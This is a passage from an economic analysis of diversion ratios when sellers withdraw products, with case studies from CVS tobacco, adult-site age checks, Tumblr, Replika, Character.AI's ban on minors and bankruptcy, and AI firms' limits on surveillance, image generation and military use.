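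The surveys probably helped cause the improvement they recorded, since the FTC published results for individual chains. In 2009 Toys "R" Us sold a Mature game to 44% of the young shoppers, a far higher rate than its competitors, and in the next survey it sold to 10%. The rating board also worked with a council of retailers and ran its own undercover purchases twice a year, according to ESRB's *FTC*. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had no comparable monitoring in its early years.

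A comparison with films and music suggests that these arrangements mattered more than any general reluctance to sell adult material to children. In 2012 Target refused all 37 young shoppers who tried to buy a Mature game, but sold R-rated DVDs, which carry a similar age limit, to 51% of those who asked. Across all the chains, 47% of minors could buy a music CD with an explicit-content warning, more than three times the figure for games.

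The surveys measure only whether a child can buy a game over the counter. A teenager could still play an older brother's copy, or ask a parent who ignored the rating to buy the game. The FTC also examined six retailers' websites for its 2009 report, and found that a customer could buy a Mature game on any of them with a gift card bought with cash. Three of the sites asked customers to confirm their age, but a child could lie. The board also had not rated most mobile games, which were appearing very quickly.

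Games released outside shops and consoles had never needed a rating. *Doom*, as bloody as anything the senators discussed, was released online about eight hours after the 1993 hearing ended, with its first episode free to download. Computer users could later buy sexual games that no console maker would license, although the online shops Steam and itch.io removed many of them in 2025.

### Critics of the ratings

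Lieberman welcomed the board in 1994, but in 1997 he complained that ratings had not stopped companies from producing very violent games. Ratings were never likely to do that, since a label lets a company keep selling such games. A strong rating can even attract customers. At the 1993 hearing, Lieberman had shown an advertisement that promoted *Splatterhouse 3* as the kind of game that rating systems "were invented for".

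Others doubted that the raters knew enough about the games they rated. The board's staff watched footage that publishers supplied and did not play the games through, so a publisher could leave something out, as *San Andreas* showed. In 2006 Senator Sam Brownback proposed requiring raters to have access to the whole game, but his bill failed. The FTC also collected complaints from health groups, academics and parents about the film, music and games industries' systems, though it noted some praise for the games industry's ratings.

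In 2005 California tried to give the limit on sales legal force by banning the sale or rental of violent games to minors. The industry sued before the ban took effect, and the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2011 by seven votes to two. Justia's *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011) explains that games are protected speech, so the state had to meet the strictest constitutional test, and it failed. The ruling left shops free to refuse minors but prevented states from making them do so.

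The industry's restraint helped it in court. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the majority opinion that the voluntary system already did much to keep seriously violent games from minors. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, quotes the passage with approval. Publishers and retailers had weakened the case for a law by doing part of what it would have required, as companies do in Maxwell and his colleagues' model.

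The ruling also removed much of the threat that might have kept retailers enforcing the age ratings. When the FTC sent out its underage shoppers again in the spring of 2012, almost a year later, retailers sold Mature games to 13% of them, the same share as before. This was a short test, though, and the FTC was still checking on the shops.

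## When one seller withdraws a product, do buyers stop or go elsewhere?

The big American chains all took the original *San Andreas* off their shelves within days, so a customer turned away at Target gained little by driving to Best Buy. When a company withdraws a product alone, its customers can more easily buy a substitute elsewhere. Researchers have measured what those customers did in a few cases, and their figures allow rough estimates of the diversion ratio.

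### Cigarettes at CVS

On September 3, 2014, the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 American shops, though no national law required it to. CVS gave up about $2 billion a year in sales, according to Fortune (2015).

*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) used records from households that report all their shopping to a market research firm. It compared 185 households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS with 8,314 that had bought them only elsewhere. Over the next year, the CVS-only households were 38% more likely to go six months without buying cigarettes, after adjustment for income, how much they bought and other differences.

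A second comparison gives a diversion ratio, the share of households that would have kept buying cigarettes from CVS but switched to another seller. Between September 2013 and February 2014, when CVS still sold cigarettes, 17% of CVS-only households stopped buying them. In the same months a year later, after the withdrawal, 27% stopped. The rate among other households was 12% in both years. So of every 100 CVS-only households, about 83 would have kept buying if CVS had kept selling. About 10 of those stopped and 73 bought elsewhere, a ratio of about 0.88. The ratio was closer to 0.78 among households that had bought at least three packs over the summer, but that group included only 51 CVS-only households after the withdrawal.

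Most people who bought cigarettes at CVS also bought them elsewhere, and these mixed shoppers bought about three-quarters of the packs that CVS sold to the panel. They were no more likely to stop buying cigarettes than people who had never bought them at CVS. If they simply bought more at their other shops, the ratio for all of CVS's cigarettes was well above 0.9.

Polinski and colleagues also reported a fall in total sales. They compared 13 states where CVS had a large market share with the three states in their data that had no CVS shops, and concluded that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, about 1% of sales. Their model estimated a sudden increase of about half a pack per smoker per month in September 2014, followed by a gradual decline. They left the increase out of the total because it was not statistically significant, but including it would shrink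 the reduction from 5.3 packs per smoker to about 1.2. All six researchers worked for CVS Health, which paid for the study and approved the article.

The other large chains did not quickly follow CVS. A year after CVS stopped selling tobacco, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids was still urging Walmart, Walgreens and Rite Aid to do the same (*One Year after Ending Tobacco Sales*). The campaign listed 25 tobacco-free chains with nearly 14,000 shops, more than half of them CVS shops. Some smaller sellers had stopped before CVS did. In *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, McDaniel and Malone (2011) studied independent pharmacies and grocers that had given up tobacco voluntarily.

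Walgreens was still selling cigarettes in 2019, but public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle to a ban. Truth Initiative (2019), an anti-smoking charity, reported that 73% of 571 self-described Walgreens shoppers favoured one. However, Walgreens stood to gain some of the smokers CVS had turned away.

### Adult sites and age checks

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring adult sites to check visitors' ages, for example with government identification, and 24 more states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest adult website, responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of those states. Its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, ignored the laws.

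Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to measure the effect of age-verification laws. They compared states that had passed a law with a weighted average of states that had not, chosen to match the earlier pattern of searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were 51% lower than expected from this comparison, and searches for its main non-complying rival were 48.1% higher. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

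These percentages do not show that nearly every lost visitor went to the rival, because each is a change from that site's own starting level and Google's public data do not give the number of searches. Google also locates people by their internet address, so someone using a VPN may appear to be in another state.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices recorded the sites they visited. Of every 100 hours they had spent on the 25 leading adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on non-complying sites, which never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 stayed on the restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs, 10 moved to the non-complying sites, and 10 stopped.

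The restricted sites lost 20 hours of viewing and their rivals gained 10, a diversion ratio of about 0.5. That is much lower than the ratio for cigarettes, but it leaves out the people who got round the block. If they are counted, four-fifths of the viewing on restricted sites continued in some form.

The panel included only adults and did not record private browsing. Desktop computers made up 87% of its devices, although Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The evidence on teenagers is indirect and conflicting. Viewing fell less among people aged 18 to 24 than among those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs, but it fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

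Brown and colleagues followed users for only about two months after each block, and an earlier case suggests that users can take longer to move elsewhere. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub's owner, then called MindGeek, after a newspaper article about non-consensual videos on its sites. Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, about 80% of its library, while its rivals kept such videos.

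*Asymmetric content moderation in search markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tracked daily visits to 48 adult sites in eight countries. MindGeek's sites lost 25 to 28 million visits a day within a month. Visits to rival sites grew only 1.3% to 1.4% a week, but after six months rivals were receiving 33 to 50 million more visits a day. Some of that growth must have had other causes, because it exceeds MindGeek's loss. Still, the results are consistent with a diversion ratio close to 1, meaning that nearly all the visits MindGeek lost went to rivals.

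In a later version of the work, Madio and colleagues found that visits to small, less regulated sites grew by 55% over the six months, compared with 10% for the mainstream rivals. Many of the small sites carry pirated videos or malicious software. If their content is also more harmful, the removal could have increased total harm under the earlier formula.

### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Tumblr, a blogging site popular with artists and fans, had allowed pornography for years. In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr's app from its App Store because some users had posted child sexual abuse images. Two weeks later, Tumblr announced that it would ban all adult content from December 17 (Stampler, 2018, *Tumblr to Ban ‘Adult Content.’ Some Users Aren’t Happy*).

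The blog Pluralistic calls it an open secret that Apple's threat to block the app caused Tumblr's ban. Fortune (2019) also blames Apple, but argues that Tumblr's owner, the telecoms company Verizon, panicked and went much further than it had to, banning erotic fan fiction along with everything else. A law passed earlier in the year of the ban had also made website operators liable for sex trafficking on their sites.

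PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019) reported that monthly page views fell 29%, from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019. But February is three days shorter, so daily traffic fell by about 21%. Tumblr was also already shrinking. Techweez (2019) gives a figure of 642 million for February 2018. If daily traffic had kept falling at its average pace from then to December, it would have fallen about 6% between December and February even without the ban. That leaves a fall of roughly 16% attributable to the ban. The true effect could be larger, since the ban was already in force for the last two weeks of December.

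PiunikaWeb reported that Pillowfort, a small rival, gained over 10,000 users in two weeks, far fewer than Tumblr lost, and then closed registration because it could not handle the demand. Others went to larger services. The Daily Dot interviewed a Finnish artist who had opened accounts on Pillowfort, Twitter, Newgrounds and Mastodon, and *Tumblrpocalypse and Platform Migration of NSFW Communities* (Tong and Wang, 2019) describes other creators moving to Twitter, OnlyFans and Patreon. A diversion ratio cannot be estimated without a count of how many people arrived at these larger services.

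Tumblr's ban on adult content stayed in place after the company that imposed it sold the site in 2019. Matt Mullenweg, whose company bought Tumblr, said three years later that he liked the old policy but could not restore it. *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography* (Griffin, 2022) reports that he blamed app stores, payment companies, and rules on checking performers' age and consent. He thought a new adult social network would need to make at least $7 million a year for every million daily users. Twitter, which already allowed adult content, continued to allow it.

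### Walmart and edited albums

Walmart's refusal to sell some music had a different result, because its suppliers changed the product. Walmart would not stock albums with the standard "Parental Advisory" label, which American record companies have put on albums with explicit lyrics since 1990. It was one of the country's largest music sellers and the only one in some small towns. Record companies began releasing versions with the offending words muted or removed, and sometimes with new artwork. The version of Nirvana's *In Utero* made for chains like Walmart had a different back cover, which listed the song "Rape Me" as "Waif Me".

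A record company could edit an album cheaply and still sell the original everywhere else, as Acclaim had done with *Mortal Kombat*. Walmart's policy therefore added a milder version to the market without removing the original, and other shops had no reason to copy it. Many of them were still selling labelled CDs to minors when the FTC sent in its underage shoppers.

Some musicians could also succeed without Walmart. Green Day refused to edit *21st Century Breakdown* for Walmart in 2009, and the album still went to number one in the United States. By then, fans could download it instead of going to another shop. There are no reliable figures on how many customers over the years accepted an edited album and how many bought the original elsewhere.

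### Playboy and Penthouse

In the cases so far, the company that withdrew a product mostly kept to its decision, but *Playboy* did not keep to its own limit. Hugh Hefner, who founded the magazine in 1953, published nude photographs but generally kept pubic hair out of them, as other magazines on open sale did. Bob Guccione's *Penthouse*, which began in Britain in 1965 and reached the United States in 1969, was more explicit. *Playboy* followed, in a contest Hefner called the "Pubic Wars", and ran its first full-frontal centrefold in January 1972.

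*Playboy* relaxed its limit before it had lost many sales. Its best-selling issue, November 1972, sold more than seven million copies. Its publishers were probably reacting to *Penthouse*'s rapid growth rather than to a fall in their own sales. Nobody recorded how many readers switched, and a reader could easily buy both. American courts were also becoming more tolerant of sexual material in those years, so *Playboy* might eventually have relaxed its limit even without a rival.

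When advertisers objected to how explicit *Playboy* had become in the mid-1970s, the magazine grew tamer again, while *Penthouse* and the newer *Hustler* went further. *Playboy* needed those advertisers, and its rivals relied more on what readers paid. Companion apps funded by subscriptions are closer to *Penthouse* in this respect.

### What sends customers to rivals

Three of the cases give a usable estimate.

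| What the seller withdrew | Why | Diversion ratio | Measured over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes at CVS (households that bought only there) | Company's choice | About 0.88 | Six months |
| Access to adult sites | State laws | About 0.5 | Two months |
| Pornhub's unverified videos | Pressure from card networks | Close to 1 | Six months |

The number of close substitutes explains much of the cigarette result. Smokers are addicted, and other shops, often on the same street, sell exactly the same brand. It is more surprising that some households stopped buying, but those that did were mostly light buyers, since only 16% of CVS-only households had bought cigarettes in all three summer months before the withdrawal.

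The estimated diversion ratio is lower for adult sites, even though they are free and a click away, which should make it higher. One reason may be that people attached to a particular site used a VPN to keep visiting it, so those who left cared less. A VPN doesn't help when a company removes the product itself, and rivals' gains were much larger when Pornhub removed its unverified videos. Something similar happened when a major site for sexual deepfakes, which are fake explicit images of real people, closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found lasting increases in activity on 4chan and two other sites, although on one of them the increase began before the closure.

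Customers who move to a rival may use its product less than they used the original. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and grew more slowly. Among the r/The_Donald members whom the researchers could trace, the most active 25% dropped to about a quarter of their former activity, while the least active 25% roughly doubled theirs. Some of the drop is statistical, because people selected for being unusually active tend to be less active later. But a separate website is also less convenient than a forum on a site that members already visit every day. Counting everyone who moves as a full customer of the rival would overstate displacement.

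Most companion apps are free to start, so switching between them is nearly as easy as switching between adult sites. But the apps are less close substitutes, because a new one lacks the old companion's memories of the user. Losing those memories might lead some people to give up and others to rebuild the same character elsewhere, and none of these cases shows which response is more common. Pornhub's rivals were still gaining visitors months after the videos disappeared, so figures from the first few weeks after a chatbot ban would probably miss many of the users who eventually move.

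## What happened when companion companies restricted their own chatbots?

Replika stopped offering erotic role-play in February 2023, after a regulator's order, and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, after lawsuits from bereaved families. Both companies took away something their users had grown attached to, at least partly under outside pressure.

### Replika and the Italian order

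Luka, an American company, markets its chatbot Replika as a companion "who cares". Basic conversation is free. For $19.99 a month, subscribers could make their Replika a partner or spouse and exchange sexual messages with it. About half of all users had a romantic relationship with their Replika.

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country without warning users. Replikas that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

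The order explains the timing of the change but not its scope. It applied only to Italy and concerned minors, yet Luka also removed the feature for adults in the United States. Luka may not have wanted to run a separate version for one country, or it may have expected other regulators to follow Italy's.

### How Replika's users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The increase in negative posts lasted nearly a month, and nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. The forum's moderators put up links to suicide prevention hotlines.

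The posts came from 3,784 accounts, on a service with about 2.5 million active users, and people who were upset had more reason to post. Software did the initial sorting, and when two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the loss of a Replika. The study is good evidence that the change distressed some users badly, but not of how many.

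To test the cause more directly, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold towards them. Mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for people who imagined no change. When the company in the scenario also let users go back to the old version, the average fell to 39. People may misjudge how they would feel, but the direction matches what happened on Reddit.

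Other surveys in the same paper suggest why the reaction was so strong. In one, 101 Replika users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and rated only a close family member higher. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 582 Reddit posts, in which users felt that their Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after. Unlike smokers who had bought cigarettes at CVS, Replika's users could not get the same product elsewhere.

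### The partial reversal

On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Luka let customers who had joined before February 1, but not newer ones, return to the old version, which allowed erotic role-play. Posts mentioning a refund had risen from 3 to 321 in the month after the change, and De Freitas and colleagues describe the reversal as a response to users' anger. Luka seems to have relaxed its limit because of its existing customers, whereas *Playboy* had done so to keep up with a rival.

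Some of those customers probably left. The researchers recruited survey participants from Reddit groups called replikarefuge and replika_uncensored, whose names suggest people were looking for the old product or a substitute. But they counted posts rather than cancelled subscriptions, so their work gives no diversion ratio. Luka survived, and the investment research firm Sacra estimates that Replika earns $24 million to $30 million a year and has about 2 million monthly users.

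In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million even though the company had restricted its product. The fine, roughly a fifth of a year's revenue by Sacra's estimate, was for failings that predated the change, including the lack of effective age checks.

Replika's limit on sexual content had little chance of becoming a norm because the company kept it in full for only seven weeks, which gave rivals hardly any time to copy it. Character.AI, which had many more users, already barred sexual content, so it can't have been following Replika.

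### Character.AI's filter on sexual content

From its early days, Character.AI filtered out explicit replies for adults as well as minors. Many users resented this, and other companies saw a chance to attract them. CrushOn.AI advertised that it had no filter, and Janitor AI also allowed sexual chat. Minh Luong's OpenCharacter let users connect AI models of their own choosing. Some were open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with their safety limits already removed. Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such models would "pretty much say anything" and that most chats on his site were romantic or sexual.

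The filter did not stop Character.AI from growing. DemandSage, a website that compiles company statistics, puts its peak at 28 million monthly users in mid-2024, well over a year after users began complaining. It had about 20 million by 2026, a fall that DemandSage attributes to cheaper and more capable general chatbots. For several years, the best-known specialist company kept a strict limit on sexual content while smaller ones sold what it refused to sell. This split market, described at the start, shows that a company can keep such a limit for years without losing most of its customers or leading its rivals to adopt one.

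The filter was also less strict in practice than on paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the site's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and other families followed.

### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

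Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the ban followed growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". From the announcement on October 29, the company limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then reduced the limit over the following weeks until that chat ended on November 25. Teenagers could keep their accounts and use characters to make videos, stories and streams. The company also introduced a system for sorting users by age.

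Character.AI was giving up a lot of use, though not necessarily a lot of money. It said at the time that more than 6 million people used it every day, for an average of 70 to 80 minutes, and that its core users belonged to Generations Z and Alpha.

The ban did not end Character.AI's legal trouble. The company settled several of the families' lawsuits in January 2026, but that same month Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from chatbots, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported. The earlier formula assumed that a company avoids expected penalties when it stops selling a product, but Character.AI and Luka both found that a company can still be penalized for past harm. A rival that has also served minors therefore has less to gain from copying the ban than the formula implies, although stopping would at least limit new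 claims.

One specialist rival has tightened its rules slightly. Rudolf Fancsiki, the Romanian developer who doubted that stronger age checks would work, raised the declared minimum age for his app, AICHIKI, from 13 to 16, and later required users to present every character they create as 16 or older. The new minimum is still two years below Character.AI's and relies on users to give their true age. The Bureau does not report why he raised it. He may have been reacting to the lawsuits, British regulation or his own discomfort at what he and his wife read when they checked flagged chats.

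### The developers who recruited its users

Other developers treated the ban as a chance to find customers. In June 2026 the Bureau published interviews with four people who had built companion or role-play sites. Noé Campo, the maker of Seewa AI, kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting it and also used Discord servers. Luong said that users arrived from Character.AI's online communities "almost immediately". He gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit himself and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. Dennis Colley described HereHaven's core users as "16 to 25, give or take".

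Seewa AI, which opened in March 2026, had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in revenue when Campo spoke to the Bureau, while OpenCharacter had 100,000 users. Even if all of those users had been American minors leaving Character.AI, the two sites would have taken in only about 5% of the 2.1 million accounts that state attorneys general say American minors had there. The Bureau also mentions larger uncensored services and dozens of other small ones, so the share who moved to rival sites could be much higher.

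The interviews show more clearly what refused users might find elsewhere. Seewa AI told its users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them. His moderation tool had flagged one as possible child sexual abuse material. Luong also read users' chats and found them "quite disturbing". On other platforms, the Bureau's reporters found one character looking for a "perfect suicide partner" and another, an uncle, promising to love the user in a "twisted and forbidden way". Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Garcia in her lawsuit, called the competition for Character.AI's former users "a race to the bottom".

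In the earlier formula, all this would make the harm per customer at a rival, h′, larger than the harm per customer at Character.AI, h. Less time spent on rival sites may partly offset this. Luong said that his average user spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter, less than half the average at Character.AI, though the top 1% spent three to four hours. The two averages may count users differently. Nobody has measured whether a teenager who chats for half as long on a site with almost no safeguards is better or worse off.

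The interviews can't show how many teenagers moved. The Bureau chose developers who were looking for displaced users, and their self-reported figures would not include a 15-year-old who gave up chatbots in November 2025. Few of the sites ask for proof of age, so their owners don't know how many users are minors. Luong collected no age data, and the Bureau doesn't say when his first wave of users arrived, so some may have come before the ban.

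Not everyone who left Character.AI in 2026 left because of the ban. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a user revolt over advertisements, tighter limits on free use, new content filters, "invasive age verification" and a new AI model that many users hated. Several Reddit forums existed only to resist the changes or find alternatives. An adult who didn't want to prove their age, or who missed the old model, would have been as useful to a new site as a banned teenager. The ban itself made the age checks necessary, because a company can't turn minors away without checking adults' ages too.

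### Visits before and after the ban

Estimated visits to Character.AI's website did not fall after the ban. DemandSage reproduces monthly figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb, and the last column below adjusts them for the length of each month.

| Month | Visits (millions) | Visits per day (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 179.9 | 5.8 |
| September 2025 | 185.1 | 6.2 |
| October 2025 (ban announced on the 29th) | 185.5 | 6.0 |
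| November 2025 (ban complete on the 25th) | 181.2 | 6.0 |
| December 2025 | 191.2 | 6.2 |
| January 2026 | 194.4 | 6.3 |

According to the attorneys general, minors held a tenth of American accounts. If minors had also made a tenth of the visits and had all left, the site would have lost about 18 million visits a month. Instead, it gained about 9 million between October and January.

Several things could have hidden a loss. The figures leave out the phone app. Teenagers could still visit to make videos and stories, and some will have passed for adults. Adult visits may also have grown. Similarweb's age breakdown starts at 18, so it excludes the group the ban was meant for. The table does rule out a collapse in the site's overall popularity in the first two months.

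Figures for the phone app are too unreliable to fill the gap. AppGoblin, which tracks app stores, estimated that Character.AI had about 179,000 installs a week in March 2026 and about 100,000 a week that August. But its estimates of total installs rose from 52.9 million to 59.5 million between those months, which implies well over 200,000 a week, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

There is even less data on rivals. Similarweb (2025) names PolyBuzz, another site for chatting with AI characters, as Character.AI's closest competitor and gives it 33.6 million visits in November 2025, under a fifth of Character.AI's total. One month of data can't show whether PolyBuzz gained from the ban, and November was probably too early to see a gain anyway, judging by Pornhub's rivals. So nobody can estimate a diversion ratio for Character.AI.

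### Why the company failed

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the ban. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Character.AI blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

Character.AI's finances suggest that something other than restraint ruined it. Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, described them in a declaration to the court, which Koebler (2026) covered for 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports the main figures, which the table below shows as monthly amounts. The 2026 costs are eight-month totals divided by eight.

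| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscriptions, best month | 2.8 |
| All revenue, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

The company's revenue in its best month would have covered only about half of its average monthly computing bill in 2025, before salaries and legal fees. (Bot Mutiny gives $5.3 million as the peak monthly revenue, but PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says that monthly revenue exceeded that figure.) Adams wrote that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability". He also described the August loss as an improvement, so the company had been losing more before. According to Koebler, the filings say that legal costs contributed to the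 bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

By a rough calculation, the ban could have had only a small financial effect. If minors had brought in a tenth of revenue, in line with their share of American accounts, losing all of that revenue from the best month would have cost about $0.5 million, compared with a loss of $8 million to $9 million in August 2026. If minors' share had been three times as large, the cost would have been about $1.6 million, at most a fifth of the loss.

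The ban may even have saved the company money. Every reply uses computing power that the company must pay for, whether or not the user pays, and probably few teenagers were subscribers. Computing costs fell by nearly a third between 2025 and 2026, but Adams attributed savings to cheaper hardware and to adapting open-weight models instead of developing the company's own. He did not separate out any effect of the ban.

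Salaries and computing came to about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak, the company would have lost about $4.2 million a month on those two costs, roughly half the loss it reported for August. Lower revenue, legal bills and other spending must account for the rest. A user revolt and the ban could each have reduced revenue, but the legal bills came from the years when minors could chat freely, so an earlier ban might have reduced them.

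Character.AI struggled despite growing demand for companions. PYMNTS reports that mobile companion apps took in $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. Character.AI had spent heavily on building models and serving millions of free users, while a developer such as Campo could open a site alone. Companies with other income can also absorb losses that Character.AI could not. Google and Meta, for instance, can pay for their chatbots with advertising revenue.

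### The sale

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered in Delaware on November 13, won the auction for Character.AI's platform on December 1, 2026. The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the buyer, and it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million, which is about three months of the company's losses. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney, which had once demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology.

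Under the announced terms, Smirks and Pangs gets no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to keeping its safety standards, but this is a promise in a press release, and the service needs to earn much more or spend much less. To bring back chat for minors, the new owner would have to recruit them again, and 42 state attorneys general have already objected to the sale over the privacy of users' conversations. Loosening the limits on adult content would be simpler, and the new owner could point to rivals' success with it.

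As of December 5, the sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, is next in line if the deal falls through. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it said it would shut the platform down if no workable bid emerged. Its adult users would then face the same choice its teenagers faced a year earlier.

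## Have the large AI companies followed one another's limits?

Most AI companionship probably takes place on general assistants such as ChatGPT, so a limit shared by the few companies that make them would cover far more conversations than Character.AI's ban did. Before adult chat, these companies faced similar choices over police facial recognition, image generators and military contracts.

### Facial recognition in 2020

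On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. On June 10, Amazon barred the police from using its system, Rekognition, for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

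Imitation would explain the speed, but so would the protests, which put pressure on all three companies at once. Civil rights groups had also campaigned against Amazon's Rekognition since 2018. Amazon's short announcement did not mention IBM. Amazon said Congress seemed ready to write rules and that a year might be long enough. IBM and Microsoft also gave up little revenue, since IBM earned little from facial recognition and Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers.

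Police forces could still buy from specialists. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet, claimed 2,400 American police agencies as users that summer and 3,100 a year later. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced his company's limit, he warned that the public would not be well served if responsible companies left the market to those unwilling to take a stand, and he asked for a law that covered everyone. Congress never passed one. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, so some of the best-known companies kept a limit while the police bought the product elsewhere. IBM's limit proved narrow, since in 2023 the company signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that included face matching.

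### Image generators

In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI had removed explicit images from the training data, and it blocked sexual requests. That August, a London company, Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. It came with a nudity filter, but anyone running the model could switch the filter off with a small change to the code, and people soon built versions specifically for pornography.

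Stability AI tightened its own limit in November, when it removed most nudity from the images it used to train version 2.0. Users complained that the new model drew people badly, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Many users stayed with the earlier version. The company could not remove that open-weight model from their computers, so the old model kept competing with its stricter successor.

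Filters had been normal at the leading AI companies for years when Elon Musk's company xAI added a "spicy" setting to the image and video generator in its Grok chatbot in 2025. Around the turn of 2026, users found that Grok would undress people in photographs, including minors. The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, records more than a million sexualised images. On January 9, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Fortune, 2026), which also suited its efforts to earn more from Grok.

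xAI promised further safeguards, but in June 2026 WIRED still found sexualised images and videos of famous women on the service, among them the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, ChatGPT and Claude immediately blocked the kind of request that Grok accepted. SpaceX, which bought xAI early in 2026, had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok.

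The stricter companies' example did not hold xAI back. Pressure on xAI came from governments, victims and the press. Two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026, according to Scripps News in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), and the European Union has banned "nudification" apps. xAI has tried to put the responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as the company's first of its kind.

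### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the promise to pause

Anthropic would not let the American military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On February 27 the government told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work.

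OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic had lost the Pentagon as a customer by insisting on two limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that his company shared those limits, and he said the new contract reflected them, although it allowed all lawful purposes. After public criticism, OpenAI tightened the wording on domestic surveillance. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. Google had moved in the same direction a year earlier, when it removed a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles, in a post that mentioned global competition.

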